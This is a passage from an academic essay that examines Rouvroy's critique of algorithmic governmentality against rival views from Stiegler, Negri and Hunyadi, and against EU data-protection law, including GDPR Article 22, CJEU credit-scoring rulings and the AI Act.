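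If organisations can instead destroy the capacity to act or not to act, it is hard to see how anyone would know, because Rouvroy has defined it as independent of what people do. A population that is fully able to disobey but chooses to obey every rule would behave exactly like one that had lost the capacity, so no study of behaviour could tell them apart.

Rouvroy would most likely answer that the capacity survives while organisations remove the conditions for exercising it. On this reading, "eradicates" is an exaggeration. The 2011 article says that maintaining the conditions of people's *puissance* is fundamentally at stake, which fits Rouvroy and Berns's view that people are losing occasions to become subjects. In 2021 Rouvroy says that algorithms promise to spare people from confronting uncertainty, which leaves the uncertainty itself in place. In *La vie n'est pas donnée*, she likewise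 writes that the new norms only seem to fit the movements of life.

This resolves the first difficulty, because places and occasions can disappear even if the capacity can't. It also largely resolves the second, because conditions, unlike capacities, are visible. An investigator can check whether people can break a rule, whether a refused applicant can reach someone who will listen, whether old records expire, and whether officials ever change their minds after a hearing. An institution that fails all these tests has removed the conditions, even if everyone seems content.

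But if the capacity survives, Rouvroy still has to say why the loss matters. Her definition rules out one plausible reply, that unused capacities wither, as the swimmer's might after twenty years on dry land, because this would make the capacity depend on what people do. A phrase in the 2011 article offers a better reply. Rouvroy says there that she is defending a "puissance subjectivante", a potentiality that makes subjects, rather than the subject itself. On this reading, people would always keep the capacity to act or refrain, but they would become subjects only when somebody calls on them and they answer. If this happened less often, fewer people would become subjects. This makes her position consistent, but it also means that potentiality alone doesn't make anyone a subject, although the essay's subtitle might suggest that it does. People also need courts and other places where someone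 has to hear them out.

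## Rival views and the points in dispute

To let someone demand a hearing from an organisation that has profiled her, many data-protection lawyers would start by giving her enforceable rights over her data. In her 2014 debate with Stiegler at the Centre Pompidou, Rouvroy called such rights necessary but thought they missed the problem, because organisations that mine data sort people in bulk and take little interest in any individual.

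### Rights over data

The best argument for data rights is that one person can use them without waiting for a government to act. In 2013 the Austrian law student Max Schrems complained to Ireland's data-protection authority that Facebook was sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could read it. Two years later the EU Court of Justice protected everyone else's data as well as his when it struck down the decision that had allowed thousands of companies to make such transfers.

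These rights also apply once an organisation matches a profile to a person. When a lender uses a pattern found across a million borrowers to score one applicant, EU law treats the score as her personal data, even though the pattern itself is about nobody in particular. She can ask to see the score, correct the facts behind it and object to how the lender uses it. This gives her a chance to speak for herself, which Rouvroy thinks people are losing.

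In an interview with the French statisticians' journal *Statistique et Société*, Rouvroy (2014) argued that lawyers have made a fetish of personal data. No profile fits anyone completely or targets only one person, so she thinks the danger lies in being put into a category that one cannot criticise. A borrower, for example, can correct her own address but has no right to correct the million other records that made frequent moves look risky. She cannot protect herself by leaving no traces, either. Rouvroy told a Paris audience that an organisation can infer a great deal about people who never go online from neighbours who do.

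Rouvroy also doubts that people will use the controls they are given. She takes three reasons from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Deleting one's traces takes effort, and each trace seems trivial. Users assume that whoever chose the default setting knew better than they do. They also care more about losing a benefit they have than about gaining a new one, so a company can keep their data just by reminding them that they would lose a personalised service.

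This is a good objection to relying on consent, but it is weaker against a right to challenge decisions. People have little at stake when they click through a privacy notice, but someone who has been turned down for a mortgage has a strong reason to find out why.

### Automation that leaves time to think

Stiegler responded directly to the Mediapart essay, citing it in the debate as one of the places where Rouvroy had raised the question of law under algorithmic governmentality. He admired her diagnosis but disagreed about what followed from it. He thought the processes she described would destroy themselves, and that banning them would be a mistake because people could put the same technologies to better use.

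Stiegler based this on the history of writing. The Greek mathematician Thales could write down each step of a proof, then go back over it and correct himself. Stiegler called such external records "tertiary retentions", to distinguish them from what people hold in mind as they listen and from what they remember later. He thought that people have always depended on these records to reason, and that digital records, the latest kind, can also support reasoning if people have tools for interpreting them. He had helped the French National Library develop such tools.

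Stiegler borrowed Kant's distinction between understanding, which orders the data of experience, and reason, which decides what to do. He saw no harm in letting machines take over much of the understanding, unless people came to think they no longer needed reason. The journalist Chris Anderson had suggested as much in 2008, when he wrote that correlations in large data sets made theories obsolete. Stiegler's counterexample was Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, who admitted to Congress a few months later that he had trusted financial models built on only about twenty years of data. Stiegler wanted engineers to "de-automatise", that is, to design automatic systems so that people can interrupt them, interpret the results and decide.

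He wanted lawyers to defend a similar gap between law and fact. A judge knows that the world is unjust and will remain so, but applies the law as a promise about how people want the world to be. No amount of data about how people behave can replace that promise.

Greek and Roman nobles had leisure to think because other people did the work. Stiegler's last argument was that automation could give everyone this leisure, provided that society shared out the time it saved. He thought society would have to do so, since robots earn no wages and companies need customers. He told the audience that Amazon had announced ten thousand robots and that everybody was going to be fired. Amazon's workforce instead grew from about 150,000 at the end of 2014 to more than 1.5 million ten years later, so he was wrong at least about the timing. He also didn't explain how workers would get the time that automation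 saves their employers.

Rouvroy accepted both of his distinctions, but she thought people also need failure. A friend who works in design had told her that when he drew on paper, his mistakes stayed visible after he crossed them out and sometimes led to something interesting, whereas on a tablet he simply deletes them. She also stressed that people have bodies, which fall ill, suffer and die in ways that nobody can fully predict or record. She thought that without the empathy this produces, a common life would be neither bearable nor desirable.

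At the end of the debate, Rouvroy said that data mining and profiling were symptoms, and that the cause was a kind of laziness that leads people to let algorithms decide for them. If she is right, Stiegler's tools won't be enough, because they only help people who are willing to interpret. But laziness doesn't explain her example of the parole officer, who follows the score because departing from it is dangerous.

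### Control over free subjects

Followers of Foucault can object that Rouvroy gives up too early on one of his main ideas, that power acts on people who remain free. The Italian Marxist philosopher Antonio Negri makes this case in *Lire Harcourt Exposed* (2016), a response to *Exposed*, the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's book on digital surveillance. Negri uses the term "algorithmic governmentality" but doesn't mention Rouvroy.

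Negri argues that those who exercise digital control need to steer people and predict what they will do only because people are free and keep moving. A person can always fail to recognise herself in the image a profile gives her. She can also withdraw from view, which makes shadow a place to hide, whereas Rouvroy's title associates it with being turned into numbers. Since control is a relation with two sides, Negri thinks the weaker side can sometimes reverse it. He therefore wants critics to study when the machine breaks down, and where people could block it or feed it false information.

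He puts his hope in cooperation among the people inside, including the programmers and other knowledge workers who build the algorithms. He doesn't expect much from heroic individuals such as Julian Assange and Edward Snowden, who resisted from outside. Companies profit from what these workers and the users know and do together. He wants the people inside to take over this machinery rather than destroy it, partly because revolutionaries who destroyed it might not know how to reorganise the data afterwards.

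Ride-hailing drivers show how this might work. If they all log off at once, the software registers a shortage and raises the fare, and they can log back in at the higher price. They have understood the system and used it together, which is a real difficulty for Rouvroy's view that whatever people do differently only improves the next prediction. But the drivers know one another, and the company needs them. In the *Statistique et Société* interview, Rouvroy points out that each consumer faces an offer alone, because the seller has fitted it to whatever is peculiar to that person. Negri doesn't explain how people in that position would begin to cooperate.

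The philosopher Mark Hunyadi, in *Du sujet de droit au sujet libidinal* (2019), starts from people's usual reply to criticism of their phones or social networks, "But it's so practical!" He argues that digital tools serve two purposes at once. A user posts a photograph of a puppy on Facebook to share it, while the company runs Facebook to extract data. Users accept the second purpose because the first is so convenient. On this account, companies do address people, but as creatures who want comfort, and people who are constantly addressed this way come to live accordingly.

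Hunyadi doesn't mention Rouvroy. He shares many of her worries but criticizes data rights more severely than she does. He thinks governments that protected individuals' choices also left markets free to impose a technological way of life that nobody chose. In his view, those individuals now care little about privacy compared with immediate satisfaction.

### Whether the subject is bypassed

Much of this disagreement comes from treating two kinds of case as one. In one, a company wants a customer to buy something, so it needs her to act. In the 2014 interview, Rouvroy gives the example of someone addicted to chocolate, whom sellers invite to buy more until she can eat no more. Rouvroy says such marketing detects weaknesses of will and understanding as they occur and exploits them before the buyer grasps her own motives. But the seller still has to influence the buyer's will to exploit its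 weakness. Hunyadi's account therefore describes this case better than Rouvroy's claim that subjects have disappeared, and Negri is right that the buyer could refuse.

A lender can turn down an applicant without needing anything from her, and refusing to recognise herself in the score won't get her the loan. The same is true of a life-insurance customer whose premium rises because software has classed her as a victim of domestic violence. In her debate with Stiegler, Rouvroy observes that the increase could be perfectly rational for the insurer, if each customer should pay for her own risk, and still be unjust, because other people have reason to share the cost of such a misfortune. In this case the insurer does bypass the subject, and Negri's freedom to refuse is little help to the customer.

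Rouvroy's claim is therefore strongest when an organisation makes a decision about someone, and weakest when an organisation tries to get someone to do something. The law she cares about deals mostly with decisions about people.

### The parole officer

Decisions about people often pass through an official, who may be under as much pressure as Rouvroy's parole officer. Rouvroy grants that a risk score may make parole decisions more objective in one sense, but she fears for another part of justice, which includes pity and can't be settled in advance by calculation.

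Rouvroy told Hourdeaux in 2015 that deciding means settling a matter under uncertainty, and that following a recommendation is not deciding. On this view, a human signature at the end of an algorithmic process is weak evidence that a person made the decision.

That creates a problem for Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, the main European rule on the subject. Since 2018, it has given people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and cases that other laws authorise. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her point of view, contest the decision and demand that a human being step in. This comes close to the hearing Rouvroy wants, but an organisation might avoid the article by having an employee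 approve whatever the computer recommends.

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made this harder. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA refused to tell her how it had weighed her data, and argued that it only supplied information while the lender decided. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained it because it did not know how the agency had arrived at it.

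The ruling supports Rouvroy's point that a recommendation can have the force of a decision, depending on how people use it. It also supports the defenders of data rights, because the woman won by asking about her own file. The ruling doesn't cover parole, which falls under a separate EU directive on police and criminal justice. Judges will also have to work out how strongly people must rely on a recommendation before it counts as a decision, and a lender could try to avoid the ruling by keeping an employee who occasionally overrules the score.

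A better safeguard would be to have the officer write down his own reasons before he sees the score, and explain why if he then changes his mind. The example isn't Stiegler's, but it is in the spirit of his proposal. The safeguard would help only if the officer's superiors also stopped punishing him for reasonable decisions that turned out badly.

### Explaining decisions or controlling systems

*Statistique et Société* introduced its interview with Rouvroy by saying that society should move towards public control of systems that make decisions about people, rather than give individuals more power over their data. Rouvroy said that people need "more public space", not more privacy. She proposed that regulators supervise how platforms present choices to users, and that they treat organisations differently according to their interests. A hospital and its patients both want the patients to recover,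 so a profile that helps choose a treatment usually serves both, whereas an airline and its passengers have opposing interests, so the passengers need more protection. She also recommended professional codes of conduct.

An example from the same interview shows why data rights may not be enough. A European funding programme encouraged engineers to help old people stay in their homes. Some proposed filling the flats with sensors to detect falls, walking at night or missed medicine. Rouvroy objected that none of them had considered that an old person might need some privacy, even if it made her less safe. Even if she consents to the sensors and can inspect every record, she has no say in what counts as a need, because the designers decided that before she consented.

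Rouvroy mostly leaves aside a weakness of public control, which is that the state supervising these systems also uses them. The French government was seeking algorithmic surveillance powers when she gave the interview to Mediapart. If people can go to court themselves, they don't have to rely on the state to restrain itself.

Rouvroy told *Statistique et Société* that she did not believe algorithms could be made transparent, because most people couldn't follow them, systems that keep learning are even harder to follow, and companies and armies can plead secrecy. The EU Court of Justice ruled on part of this problem in February 2025. An Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of which personal data the company had used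 and how, and that a complicated formula was not enough. A company that pleads trade secrecy must show the material to a court or regulator, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

This judgment mainly supports the case for data rights, since it shows that people can get a useful explanation without reading any code. But the explanation covers only how a company used a customer's data, and leaves open whether anyone should judge people by patterns in data at all.

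Rouvroy went further in 2015, when she told Hourdeaux that the ban on fully automated decisions should cover all data, not only personal data. She also wanted employers to have to disprove hidden discrimination, for example when a recruitment algorithm has learned from firms that already avoid people from certain districts.

Employers in the EU already have to disprove discrimination, but only after the applicant has produced facts that suggest it. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to be told whether the employer hired someone else or on what grounds, although a judge may take the employer's silence into account. Rouvroy would have required employers to disprove discrimination whenever an applicant suspected it. This would help people whom an algorithm has left with no evidence, but it would also expose employers to many unfounded complaints. She conceded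 that objectivity is very hard to prove, but she thought the difficulty was useful because it would make employers take responsibility again. A large firm might instead answer every complaint with a statistical report, without anyone giving the applicant a reason.

Some legal scholars have approached the question of responsibility by asking whether AI systems should have their own legal status. Diana Mocanu and Pierre Walckiers, in an article for a journal issue edited by Djordjevic and Raptopoulos, *Métamorphoses du (sujet de) droit* (2026), trace this debate to gaps in liability rules, for example when a credit-scoring algorithm harms someone. They consider legal categories between person and thing, or beyond both. Rouvroy's proposal to make the people who use algorithms responsible for them would fill at least part of the same gap without a new category, and it would give the injured person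 a human being to question.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to the public control Rouvroy asked for. It regulates systems whether or not they use personal data, and the definition that Mocanu and Walckiers quote covers predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. The Act bans using AI to predict, solely from a profile or personality traits, that someone will commit a crime. This ban applies even if the person profiled never finds out or brings a case. It is the clearest support in EU law for Rouvroy's view that some uses of profiles should be stopped before they begin.

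The Act also gives individuals a right to an explanation when an organisation relies on certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects them. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Legislators set this right to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules on which it depends. By including both the ban and the right to an explanation, legislators treated public control and individual rights as complementary, because a regulator can keep a bad system off the market but only the person turned down can say what the system got wrong about her.
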